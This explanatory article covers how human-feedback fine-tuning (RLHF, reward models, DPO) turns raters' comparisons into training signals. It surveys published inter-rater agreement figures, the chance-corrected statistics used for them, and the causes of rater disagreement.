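# What fine-tuning on human feedback instils, and whether raters share a standard of correctness

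## How do people's ratings shape a language model?

Human-feedback fine-tuning adjusts an already trained language model so that it gives the kinds of answer people prefer. A developer pays people, called raters, to judge the model's answers, and a training procedure uses their judgements to make some answers more likely and others less likely. Papers also call raters annotators, labelers or contractors. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used in 2022 to turn its language model GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

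Developers adopted fine-tuning on human feedback because they could not fully specify what makes an answer good. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) observe in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that people recognise acceptable behaviour far more easily than they can define it. A rater's judgement can mean that an answer is right, by a standard that other people share and that the rater would apply again tomorrow, or that the rater likes it. What a model learns in training depends partly on the raters and partly on the arithmetic that turns their judgements into a training signal.

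### Pretraining and demonstrations

A language model assigns probabilities to text. Lambert, in *Lecture 1* of his course on RLHF, describes how the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the ones before it. Repeating that step produces an answer. In pretraining, the first stage, developers run the model over a very large body of text, much of it from the web, and adjust its parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next.

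Pretraining teaches a language model to predict the next token on a web page, and nothing in this objective favours a helpful answer over an unhelpful one. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which introduced InstructGPT, points out that this goal differs from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A good model should know about the misconception but should not assert it in half of its answers. A later stage of training therefore has to select among the behaviours that pretraining makes available.

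Raters first shape a language model through demonstrations, which are good answers they write to a set of prompts. Developers fine-tune the model by continuing its next-token training on those answers. They usually leave the prompts out of the training loss, so the model learns to answer prompts rather than write them, as Lambert explains in *Lecture 2*. For InstructGPT, OpenAI hired about 40 contractors and assembled demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts.

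### Comparisons and the reward model

Good answers take time to write, and a person can often pick the better of two answers without being able to write either. In the next stage, a rater therefore sees a prompt with two answers and marks the better one. This judgement is called a comparison. OpenAI's raters ranked four to nine answers at a time, which takes less time per comparison because a ranking of four answers contains six pairs and a ranking of nine contains 36.

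Some interfaces record not only which answer a rater prefers but how strongly. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale for this. According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, developers still reduced each rating to a binary signal before training, with one answer marked as chosen and the other as rejected. The chosen answer may not be correct, since the rater may have picked the less wrong of two wrong answers.

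A reward model turns these comparisons into scores. It is usually a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number, r, for any answer to any prompt. To connect scores with comparisons, developers borrow a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. In its original form each item has a positive strength p, and a judge prefers A to B with probability p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)). Writing each strength as e raised to the power r gives the version in common use:

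P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Two answers with equal scores each win half the time, and the higher-scoring answer wins more often as the gap widens. Because only the gap matters, adding ten to every score leaves every prediction unchanged. The scale therefore has no zero point that separates acceptable answers from unacceptable ones. Rafailov and colleagues show that the amount added can even differ between prompts, as long as it is the same for every answer to a given prompt. Comparing answers to the same prompt can thus show how much better one is than another, but not whether any of them is good.

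Training the reward model means minimising the following loss, averaged over all comparisons:

loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The loss is about 0.13 if the reward model scores the chosen answer two points above the rejected one, and about 2.13 if it scores the chosen answer two points below. Each training step shifts the scores towards the raters' ranking.

A small case shows what the fitted numbers mean. Four raters compare answers A and B, and three of them choose A. Let d stand for the gap r(A) − r(B). The average loss is then

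−(3/4) log sigmoid(d) − (1/4) log sigmoid(−d)

and its derivative with respect to d is sigmoid(d) − 3/4. The loss is lowest where the derivative is zero, that is, where sigmoid(d) = 3/4. Solving for d gives ln(0.75 / 0.25) = ln 3, or about 1.10. The gap is the logarithm of the odds, three to one, that a rater prefers A, which is also how Ouyang and colleagues define it. Had all four raters chosen A, no finite gap would minimise the loss, and training on this pair alone would keep pushing the two scores apart.

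Real datasets seldom look like this example, because raters cover only a small sample of possible prompts and answers. The reward model has to extrapolate to the rest. Halpern and colleagues add that it also has to extrapolate from the raters who took part to the much larger population who will use the language model.

### Reinforcement learning and the drift penalty

Raters take no direct part in the next stage. The language model receives prompts without answers (31,000 of them for InstructGPT) and writes its own. The reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more probable. The objective has two terms:

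maximise: average reward − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π is the model in training and π_ref is the starting model, usually one already trained on demonstrations. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far π's probabilities have moved from those of π_ref, and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only for answers resembling those it was trained on, so a language model that drifts too far may get high scores for answers that no rater would like. Without the penalty, the language model may also end up repeating a few high-scoring answers.

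This objective has an exact solution. The best model gives each answer a probability proportional to

π_ref(answer) × e^(r(answer) / β)

Suppose the starting model was equally likely to give A or B in the four-rater case, where the reward gap was ln 3. With β = 1, the solution gives A three times as often as B, which happens to match the vote. With β = 0.1, it gives A 3^10 (about 59,000) times as often. The raters' judgements are the same in both cases, so the developer's choice of β determines whether the minority's answer remains common or almost disappears. Actual training only approximates the exact solution, but the effect is general. Halpern and colleagues warn that when the penalty is weak, even a small gap in reward can shift a large share of the model's probability.

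### Direct preference optimisation

Training a reward model and then running reinforcement learning against it is laborious, and in 2023 Rafailov and colleagues found a way to reach the same target in one step. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), starts from the exact solution above and solves it for the reward:

r(answer) = β log(π(answer) / π_ref(answer)) + β log Z

Z is a sum over every possible answer to the prompt, and computing it is prohibitively expensive. But the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards, and Z is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that contains no reward model:

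loss = −log sigmoid(β log(π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)) − β log(π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)))

The scores now come from the language model itself. An answer's implicit reward is β times the logarithm of the factor by which its probability has changed since the start of training. In the four-rater case, this loss is lowest when the implicit rewards of A and B differ by ln 3, as before. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains that the drift penalty still applies, through the reference model.

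In the original experiments, on models of up to six billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as reinforcement learning at controlling sentiment, summarising and holding a dialogue. Lambert judges that reinforcement learning still leads in practice, though he concedes that its advantage is hard to quantify. Both methods fit the same formula to the same kind of comparison, so conclusions about what raters' judgements instil through one apply to the other.

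### One scale, with disagreement as error

That formula makes the strong assumption that a single function r, the same for every rater, fixes the quality of every answer. Nobody observes r directly, so the formula treats raters' choices as noisy measurements of it. If a rater picks B when r(A) is higher, that choice counts as a random error. Halpern and colleagues point out that this treats raters as interchangeable and conflict between them as noise around a common truth.

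The three-to-one vote could have arisen in different ways. All four raters may have found the choice close, so that each would pick A three times in four. Or three may firmly prefer A and the fourth firmly prefer B, and they would vote the same way however often they were asked. The fitted gap is 1.10 in both cases, although only the first fits the assumption that raters share a scale and differ through random error.

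*From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes two ways in which human judgement departs from the assumption that each answer can be given a single score. First, preferences can run in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, typically because a different quality decides each comparison. No three scores can reproduce that order. Second, raters can want different things. The paper cites a result by Qin and colleagues that, in this case, pairwise comparisons alone cannot recover the mixture of preferences behind the data, and rankings of three or more answers are needed. When raters really conflict, fitting a single score is in effect a way of counting votes, whether or not the developer intended it.

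The formula is still useful, but how good an approximation it is depends on how often raters agree. Lambert calls it "a useful approximation, not a law of nature", and Halpern and colleagues grant that methods built on it have worked well on tasks where raters largely agree.

### Where human ratings still enter training

The three-stage recipe of 2022 is now a simplification, and people no longer supply every part of it. Models write most of the demonstrations. In *Lecture 7* of the same course, a survey of practice in 2026, Lambert considers the question of whether people or models should write them largely settled, because strong models produce better example answers at scale than most human writers. People still write examples for unfamiliar work, such as the healthcare and law tasks Lambert mentions.

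Developers can do without raters where a program can check the answer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model receives a reward when its solution to a mathematics problem matches the known answer or its code passes the tests. Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe from 2024, used this technique in a small final stage, on about 10,000 prompts, after training on about a million preference pairs. The developers of DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, used it far more, training on reasoning problems until the gains levelled off. They added reward models for general preferences only in the final stage, to refine the result. Lambert reports that the role of reinforcement learning has continued to grow in the recipes of 2026.

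AI feedback has taken over much of what lies between these two. A language model can judge which of two answers is better, sometimes against written principles. Lambert estimates that a human comparison costs from one dollar to more than ten, and an AI comparison less than a cent. Some research favours sending the hard cases to people and most of the rest to a model. Yet the leading laboratories still regard their human preference data as a competitive advantage. People outside the companies don't know how much of it goes into the latest models, so any account of current practice is partly guesswork.

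The clearest remaining use of human ratings is for questions that no program can settle. Lambert says in *Lecture 8* that developers turn to preferences when there is no right answer, such as when judging which of two poems is better or which of two tones is kinder. Safety is another such area, though the evidence here is second-hand. *RLAIF vs RLHF*, an article by the vendor OpenTrain AI, reports that Anthropic's documents on Claude 4 and its 2026 constitution describe crowd workers choosing between answers and experts trying to provoke harmful output.

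Evaluation also depends on people. AI judges score answers cheaply, but developers need human labels to check whether the scores match people's judgements. Arena, which runs a public website where visitors choose between two models' answers, has built a business on demand for such judgements. It reached annualised revenue of about $100 million in 2026, within roughly eight months of launching a paid service for companies.

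As automatic rewards take over tasks with checkable answers, people are left to judge taste, tone and acceptable risk, where a shared standard is probably hardest to find.

### Shared, stable, correct

The question of whether ratings can give a model a standard of correctness has three parts, and evidence on one does not settle the others.

Two raters who see the same pair of answers may choose differently. The agreement rate is the share of items on which they choose alike. The same rater may also choose differently a week later, or when the two answers swap places on the screen. Lambert holds that preferences drift both during and after the collection of ratings, and a model trained on a drifting preference preserves what the rater thought at the time of rating.

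Raters may agree with one another and with their own earlier judgements and still be mistaken, for example if they all prefer a fluent, confident answer that contains a false claim. A rater who disagrees with all the others may be the only one who checked. The loss function's only human input is a record of which answer the rater chose, so it has no term for whether that choice was consistent, shared by other raters or correct.

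## How often do raters agree with one another?

In most published training projects, two raters comparing the same pair of answers from a language model choose the same one roughly 60% to 77% of the time. They would agree half the time if they chose at random, so the raw rate overstates how much judgement they share.

### Correcting for chance

With more than two raters, researchers usually average the agreement rate over all pairs. People who judge at random also agree on some items, and they agree on more of them when one judgement is much commoner than the rest. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed rate with the rate two raters would reach if each used every label as often as they do now but paid no attention to the items:

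kappa = (observed rate − chance rate) / (1 − chance rate)

Kappa is 1 when raters always agree, 0 when they agree as often as they would by chance, and negative when they agree less often than that.

Suppose two raters agree on 73% of comparisons and each picks answer A half the time. By chance, both would pick A on 25% of comparisons and both would pick B on another 25%, so they would agree on 50%. Kappa is then (0.73 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.46, which means their agreement is a little less than halfway between chance and perfect agreement.

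Now suppose two raters read 1,000 answers and mark the harmful ones. Each marks 100, and they agree on 900 of the 1,000. That 90% rate is well above 73%, but chance alone would produce agreement on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the answers, nearly all of it on harmless ones, so kappa is only (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. Kappa is low because only 50 answers were marked by both raters. Each marked another 50 that the other passed, and neither marked the remaining 850, so when one rater marks an answer as harmful, the other does too only half the time.

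Krippendorff's alpha works from disagreement instead:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Observed disagreement is the average difference between two judgements of the same item. Expected disagreement is the average difference between two judgements drawn at random from the whole pool. For large samples, alpha gives the same values as kappa in the two cases above: 1 − 0.27/0.50 = 0.46 and 1 − 0.10/0.18 = 0.44. Alpha has the advantage of working with any number of raters, even if some of them skipped items, and it can count a large difference on a graded scale as worse than a small one. A weighted form of kappa can also count larger differences as worse, usually by squaring the distance between two scores, so that a 0 against a 4 counts sixteen times as much as a 0 against a 1.

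### One rate, two patterns of opinion

Neither statistic shows how disagreement is spread across the items. The raters who trained InstructGPT agreed on 72.6% of their judgements, and at least two very different situations could produce that number.

Two different patterns of opinion could each produce an agreement rate of 72.6%. In the first, raters split in the same proportion on every item. If a share p of raters favours one answer, two raters drawn at random agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². This equals 0.726 when p is about 0.84, so every item has a clear favourite and about one rater in six dissents. In the second, raters are unanimous on about 45% of items and evenly divided on the rest. Two raters then agree on all of the unanimous items and half of the others, which also gives 72.6%.

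The difference matters for training. If raters split 84/16 on every item, asking more people would settle almost any comparison, and a perfect reward model could predict a single rater's choice 84% of the time. If they are evenly divided on 55% of the items, asking more people would not produce a majority on those items, and even a perfect reward model could predict a single rater's choice no more than about 73% of the time.

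Three raters per item are not enough to tell these situations apart. Under either pattern, three independent raters would be unanimous on 59% of items and split two to one on 41%, because with only two options, the rate at which pairs agree determines how often three raters are unanimous. A fourth rater would reveal the difference. Four raters would split two to two on about 11% of items if opinion divides 84/16 on every item, but on about 21% if raters are unanimous on some items and evenly divided on the rest.

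### The early figures

Some of the first work on fine-tuning language models from human feedback found that raters and researchers judged by different standards. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), Ziegler and colleagues asked people to pick the best of four texts, where chance agreement is 25%. The researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time, but with their paid raters only 38% or 46%, depending on the task. If all four options were equally popular, those rates correspond to kappas of about 0.47, 0.17 and 0.28.

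Stiennon and colleagues, who in 2020 trained a summarisation model at OpenAI, worked much more closely with their raters. They gave detailed instructions, answered questions and sent feedback. Their raters agreed with the researchers on 77% ± 2% of comparisons. The researchers, who had designed the task, agreed with one another on 73% ± 4%, so poorly trained raters cannot have been the main source of disagreement.

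For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues report that the raters who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% ± 1.5% of the time. A separate group, who had not passed the screening test and supplied no training data, agreed 77.3% ± 1.3% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues call these rates "quite high", comparing them with the 73% agreement among the summarisation researchers. If the ratings are treated as balanced two-way choices, the rates correspond to kappas of about 0.45 and 0.55. The two ranges do not overlap, so the unscreened group does seem to have agreed more. The screening tested, among other things, whether raters could identify harmful output (see the section on rater selection below), but selecting raters this way evidently did not make their judgements more alike.

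Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) reports a lower rate: when the company's researchers checked the crowdworkers' judgements afterwards, they agreed with them about 63% of the time, which the paper describes as poor. The crowdworkers had largely applied their own ideas of what was helpful or harmful, and the company did not filter them by agreement. Agreement would be 63% if opinion on every comparison split about three to one, as in the four-rater example of the previous section.

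This figure measures agreement between raters and researchers, so it shows how closely the raters match the developer's judgement. InstructGPT's figure measures agreement among raters, which shows how far they share a judgement of their own. A group of raters could score well on one measure and badly on the other.

### Cleaned datasets and expert graders

Recent datasets sometimes report much higher agreement, but much of the increase comes from processing the ratings after they are collected. *HelpSteer2* (2024), an open dataset for training reward models, had about 1,000 raters score answers on several qualities. Their first helpfulness scores had a weighted kappa of 0.465. This rose to 0.706 after the vendor put every judgement through at least two human reviews and automated checks.

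*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes more than 40,000 comparisons made for NVIDIA by over 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions, including specialists in science, programming and languages other than English. Agreement between raters, measured by weighted kappa, is 0.890 overall. But three to five people judged each comparison, and NVIDIA kept only the three judgements closest to one another. It then discarded any comparison on which those three differed by more than two points on a scale from −3 to 3, and any for which a rater had found neither answer valid.

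Keeping only the most similar judgements can produce perfect agreement even from random ratings. Suppose five raters choose between A and B by tossing coins. At least three must choose the same option, so keeping the three most similar judgements yields unanimous agreement on every item and a kappa of 1. The effect on NVIDIA's data would be weaker, because its scale has six grades and not every item had five raters. Wang and colleagues credit the post-processing, together with strict recruitment and quality control, for the high figure. The figure measures how consistent the finished dataset is, which matters to anyone training on it, but not how often two specialists agree before anyone removes the outliers.

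OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) measured agreement among experts without that filter. It collected realistic tasks from 44 occupations and had professionals in each field compare AI models' work with a human expert's. The graders did not know which was which, though they could sometimes guess from the style. Although a comparison took more than an hour on average, the experts agreed with one another on only 70.8% of the judgements, and an automated grader agreed with them on 65.7%.

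The GDPval rate is more generous than a plain agreement rate because a grader who declares a tie gets half credit for agreeing with one who declares a winner. A verdict scores 1 if the model's work is better, 0 if the human's is better and 0.5 for a tie, and the agreement between two graders is 1 minus the difference between their scores. Patwardhan and colleagues give no chance-corrected figure because, they say, the usual statistics apply less directly to ordered scores. But alpha and weighted kappa both have versions for ordered scores, and NVIDIA used one. Without a correction, the safest reading is that professionals who spent an hour grading agreed about as much as InstructGPT's contractors did in 2022, though the professionals' material was much harder.

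The table lists the published figures. In the last column, values marked ≈ are calculated from the agreement rate using the kappa formula, assuming every option is equally common. The other values are as published.

| Year | Task | Whose judgements | Agreement rate | Corrected for chance | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Best of four texts | Researchers with one another | about 60% | ≈ 0.47 | Ziegler and colleagues, in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* |
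| 2020 | Better of two summaries | Researchers with one another | 73% ± 4% | ≈ 0.46 | Stiennon and colleagues, in Ouyang and colleagues |
| 2022 | Answers to varied prompts | About 40 screened contractors | 72.6% ± 1.5% | ≈ 0.45 | Ouyang and colleagues |
| 2022 | Answers to varied prompts | Unscreened contractors | 77.3% ± 1.3% | ≈ 0.55 | Ouyang and colleagues |
| 2022 | Better of two chat replies | Crowdworkers with researchers | about 63% | ≈ 0.26 | *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* |
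| 2024 | Helpfulness scores | About 1,000 raters | not given | 0.465, then 0.706 after review (weighted kappa) | *HelpSteer2* |
| 2025 | Better of two answers, six grades | Over 6,400 raters, 3–5 per item | not given | 0.890 after filtering (weighted kappa) | Wang and colleagues |
| 2025 | Professional work products | Experts in 44 occupations | 70.8%, with half credit for ties | not given | Patwardhan and colleagues |

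### Which tasks bring agreement

Raters agree most when the things they compare are plainly different. In the 2020 summarisation project, researchers agreed about 65% of the time when both summaries came from the same model and about 80% of the time on the easiest pairs. They agreed about 95% of the time on comparisons they had discussed, so discussion could resolve some of the ordinary disagreement.

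In GDPval, too, experts agreed most about the weaker models, whose work they could more easily tell from a professional's and were less likely to prefer. Part of that difference may be due to chance agreement, as with the harm flag. If every grader rejects a weak model's work nine times in ten, two graders will agree on 82% of cases by chance, even if they respond to different flaws or to none.

As models improve, raters will more often have to choose between two good answers, so agreement should fall. Anthropic's 2022 work provides indirect evidence for this. Its reward models predicted raters' choices less accurately when both answers scored highly, and one explanation Anthropic offered was that good answers are harder to tell apart. Figures from 2020 and 2022 may therefore overstate how often raters agree when they compare 2026 models.

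Agreement also depends on what raters are asked. To give one overall preference, they must weigh different qualities against each other, and not all raters weigh them the same way. *Safe RLHF* (2023) trained separate models of helpfulness and harm. Its crowdworkers agreed on 69.0% of judgements about helpfulness and 66.5% of those about safety, but on only 61.7% when they gave a single verdict covering both. If both options were equally common, the three kappas are about 0.38, 0.33 and 0.23. When the project inspected a tenth of the work, it approved fewer than 80% of the single verdicts, compared with at least 90% of the separate ones.

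Raters seem to agree least about what an assistant ought to do for a person. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025) tests whether AI assistants support their users' agency, meaning users' control over their own choices. For the benchmark, 468 online workers scored 900 answers, with about five scores per answer. The average alpha between one worker and the mean score of the others was 0.320. This is low, especially because the mean of several people's scores varies less than one person's score.

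People fall short of near-perfect agreement even on plain matters of fact. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026), trained readers recorded whether research papers reported particular details, such as how many raters took part. After three weeks of training, three readers agreed with the two lead authors on 81% of the yes-or-no questions, with a kappa of 0.51. The test covered only five papers, and a model paragraph elsewhere in the study gives 73% and 0.54 for what appears to be the same exercise. Still, the kappa is only slightly higher than the one InstructGPT's contractors reached on open-ended preferences. Careful readers evidently disagree because it is hard to find a fact in a long document.

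*Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020), a survey, attributes low agreement to either a badly defined task or texts that do not reliably differ. Agreement in the studies it covers is usually below the acceptable range on most scales. It also cites Amidei and colleagues, who warn that researchers should not always aim for the highest possible agreement, because natural language is so varied. Researchers can raise agreement by narrowing the question until it leaves little room for judgement, but the raters may then be agreeing about something other than what the researchers wanted to know.

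### How many raters does an item need?

Developers often ask only one person about each comparison in their training data. The 2020 summarisation project usually did this to cover more comparisons, although a single rater's choice matched the researchers' 72% of the time, compared with 77% for the majority choice of three raters. When people evaluate finished models, three to five raters usually judge each item. *Forest vs Tree* (2025), by Pandita, Korn and colleagues at the Rochester Institute of Technology and Google Research, tests whether that is enough by examining how to divide a fixed number of judgements between more items and more raters per item.

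They answered it by simulation, because collecting hundreds of judgements on each of thousands of items would cost too much. The simulator gives every item its own mixture of opinion, for example 70% "toxic" and 30% "not toxic", drawn from a distribution fitted to real data. It then generates three sets of responses, one for the human raters and one for each of two models, A and B. Model A's responses come from the same mixture as the humans', so A is as good as a model can be. For model B, the simulator replaces part of the mixture with noise. Since A is better by construction, a good evaluation should detect the difference. The researchers ran the simulation 1,000 times for each combination of total judgements (from 100 to 50,000) and raters per item (from one to 500), and looked for the smallest total at which the difference was statistically significant.

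The mixtures came from five datasets: social media comments rated for toxicity, chatbot conversations rated for safety, texts that people in 21 countries rated for offensiveness, and two sets of labels on tweets about work. On every dataset, a total of 1,000 judgements or fewer was enough for at least one way of scoring the models, almost always with more than ten raters per item. In Google's summary of the work, *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) conclude that one, three or five raters per item are often too few.

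That conclusion depends on what the evaluation is for. If a model only has to match the most popular human answer, extra raters add little. With a moderate amount of noise in model B, one or two raters per item gave the best result on four of the five datasets, and the money was better spent on more items. If the model has to reproduce the whole spread of opinion, including the minority's share, the best number of raters per item ranged from 40 to 240. Three raters are therefore too few mainly for someone who wants the data to record disagreement, while someone who treats disagreement as error around a single right answer can use fewer.

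Even for the spread of opinion, the number of raters needed depends on the statistical test. Significance tests favoured dozens of raters or more, but confidence intervals tended to be narrowest with one to ten. Pandita and colleagues acknowledge that they simulated only one kind of noise and did not check the results on newly collected data. The fit to the tweets also looks doubtful, because real tweets surely differ more than the fitted values do. On one of the two questions, those values give every tweet almost the same mixture of answers, with the share for the most common answer at about 71% and typically varying by only a percentage point or so.

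Related work mostly supports collecting more ratings per item. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), which used seven datasets, found that as many as 100 responses per item can give more reproducible results than fewer, for the same total budget. The simulations described so far treat each response as if it came from a new person, but in practice one rater judges many items and brings the same leanings to all of them. When *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) added this to the simulation, the best number of raters for one measure of error rose from 40 to 100 on the chatbot conversations and from 9 to 20 on the toxicity data.

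### Missing figures

Many studies that rely on human judgement give no figure for agreement between raters. Mei and colleagues read 284 papers from computational linguistics conferences in 2024 and 2025 in which people evaluated longer generated texts. Only 46% reported agreement. The omission is sometimes reasonable, because a study may have had a single rater, or its raters may have settled their differences by discussion. But even among papers that reported using more than one rater, only 51% gave a figure. The median number of raters, where reported, was three.

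About 30% of the papers explained how they resolved disagreements. Of these, 38% used a majority vote and 24% averaged the ratings, the two most common methods. In the papers that gave no explanation, readers cannot tell whether a published score reflects a consensus or a narrow majority.

Reporting of rater agreement seems to have improved from a low base. An earlier count, cited in *Evaluation of Text Generation*, found agreement figures in 18% of 135 papers on text generation. *LongEval* (2023), a study of how people evaluate long summaries, found them in 12 of 44 papers, or 27%. The three samples cover different kinds of paper, so they only suggest a trend.

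Published agreement rates can also depend on which raters were kept. For *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a system for simulating human feedback, Dubois, Li and colleagues started with 34 crowdworkers and kept the 16 who agreed with one of the authors on more than 70% of test questions. Agreement within such a group is partly a result of how its members were selected. Developers have the least reason to measure agreement among unselected raters, which would show how far people in general share a standard.

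## Why do raters disagree?

Two raters may choose different answers because one of them made a mistake in applying a standard they share. They may also disagree because they want different things, in which case they may have no common standard. An agreement rate counts both kinds of disagreement in the same way.

### Five sources of disagreement

The simplest source of disagreement is a slip, which the rater would correct if someone pointed it out. Suppose a user asks how many days February 2100 will have, and one answer gives 28 and the other 29. A rater who knows that every fourth year is a leap year, but forgets that most century years are exceptions, will choose 29. Both this rater and one who chooses 28 want the correct number.

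A request can also be underspecified, so that two good answers respond to different readings of it. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who told a model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One answer described itself in the first person as robust and scalable, while the other displayed a command prompt and asked what to do next.

Raters' tastes differ even when the request is clear. Another user in the same collection asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and got one answer of 356 words and another of 53. A rater who likes to see every consideration may choose the long answer and a rater in a hurry the short one, without either thinking the other rater is wrong.

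Differences in values are harder to accept. A third user asked for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One answer was that physical discipline is not acceptable, and the other was the start of a list of methods. A rater who thinks hitting animals is wrong will probably think everyone else should reject the list too.

Finally, raters may interpret the same criterion differently. Suppose a user writes that she has failed her driving test for the third time and feels useless. One answer comforts her, and the other sets out a month of practice. If raters are asked which answer is more helpful, those who take "helpful" to mean supportive may choose the first, while those who take it to mean actionable may choose the second. A rater who takes it to mean informative may wish that either answer had explained how examiners mark the test.

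A written scale can settle such a question in advance. In *VIBE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for personalised chatbots, supportive language with little practical value scores two out of five for helpfulness, and the top score requires both emotional validation and specific guidance. A rater using this scale would give a low score to an answer that only comforts the learner driver, even if the rater thinks comfort is what she needs.

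A broad criterion can also hide differences that raters would care about if they noticed them. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) compared chatbots' emotional support under several personas. Expert raters looking for specific behaviours, such as moral endorsement, found differences between the answers that lay raters' helpfulness scores did not show. When lay raters looked for endorsement, a majority of them identified it in only 60% of the cases that both experts had marked.

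One disagreement can have several sources. The question about pets is morally charged and also ambiguous, because "physically discipline" might mean striking a pet or holding it back on a lead.

### How common is each source?

Zhang and colleagues looked for the causes of disagreement in two datasets. In MultiPref, four raters judged each of about 10,000 pairs of answers. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored both answers in each of about 12,000 pairs, and the researchers included the ratings that the dataset's makers had discarded because of high disagreement. They counted a pair as divisive if raters preferred different answers, unless nobody had more than a slight preference. 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs were divisive.

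The researchers then read samples of the divisive pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories. A pair could have more than one cause, so each column of the table adds up to about 160%.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecified request | 20% | 22% |
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
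| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| What the model is able to do | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| One kind of refusal or another | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences, not raters' errors. In their count, raters disagree over length and format far more often than over anything resembling a moral conflict. Disagreements over safety and kinds of refusal appear only in the MultiPref dataset, so the mix of causes evidently depends on a dataset's prompts and answers.

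The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than it looks from the percentages. The researchers left out pairs with only slight preferences, which removed many of the close calls where a careless choice is most likely to change the result. They also inferred the causes of disagreement from the answers, without asking the raters. Two answers almost always differ in length, but that difference alone doesn't show whether length decided anyone's choice. When three of the researchers classified the same 50 pairs from each dataset, they agreed with kappas of only 0.59 and 0.58. None of the ten categories covers raters interpreting a criterion differently. For example, a rater who prefers the shorter answer may like brevity, or may believe that a helpful answer gets to the point.

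Raters' own explanations may understate the influence of style. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) used a language model to classify the reasons that HelpSteer2's raters wrote for their choices, and stylistic factors appeared in only 5.9% of them. That figure excludes length and complexity, which HelpSteer2 treats as separate criteria. The raters also had instructions to concentrate on substance, so they had reason not to mention stylistic preferences.

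### The same items in two formats

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, looked for the cause of disagreement by changing how raters judged answers. They took 720 prompts, each with two answers, from Anthropic's 2022 dataset and asked 33 postgraduate students to judge the answers in two formats. In one format, the students scored each answer from 1 to 5. In the other, they saw both answers together, chose the better one or neither, and indicated how large the difference was. The same two students judged each item in both formats, at different times.

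The instructions asked about the "quality" of an answer and deliberately left the word undefined. In one item, a user insists on stealing a car. One answer warns him of the danger and suggests a ride-hailing app, while the other tells him that the law exists for a reason. A student who takes quality to mean usefulness might prefer the first answer, while one who takes it to mean firmness might prefer the second.

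The students disagreed about as much when they compared the answers directly as when they scored them separately. They made the same choice on 59% of items in direct comparisons (kappa 0.40) and on 54% when the researchers worked out the choice from the scores (kappa 0.38). These results don't support the common assumption among developers that comparisons are more reliable than scores.

However, the students disagreed about different items in each format. Dsouza and Kovatchev called an item ambiguous if its two judgements were at least three points apart. The sets of ambiguous items in the two formats had an overlap of 0.25, where 1 would mean identical sets. The researchers conclude that disagreement depends more on the design of the task than on the items.

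That may go too far. About 10% of the scores and 13% of the comparisons were ambiguous. If these two sets were unrelated, they would overlap by only about 0.11 to 0.15, depending on how single scores are matched to pairs, so some items seem to divide people in either format. The students also never judged the same item twice in the same format. Their judgements may have changed because the format changed, or because people do not always judge the same item the same way, which is the subject of the next section.

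Dsouza and Kovatchev also name the choice of raters as a cause of disagreement, but they tested this only by replacing the students with language models of up to eight billion parameters. The items on which those models differed most overlapped with the students' ambiguous items by less than 0.07. Small models therefore predict poorly where people will disagree, but the experiment cannot show whether a different group of people would have disagreed about the same items.

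### When several answers are acceptable

Raters who must choose between two answers can appear to disagree even when each would accept both. For example, a model might say that Malaysia became independent in 1957, when the Federation of Malaya did, or in 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia. Two Malaysians who accept both dates may still pick different ones if they have to choose.

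In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed the forced choice. They collected topics from Malaysian forums, social media and podcasts, and used a language model to turn them into prompts on matters such as religion, language and work. Three models each answered every prompt. Three participants marked each answer as acceptable or not and gave a short reason. After filtering, the study had 20 participants and 107 prompts.

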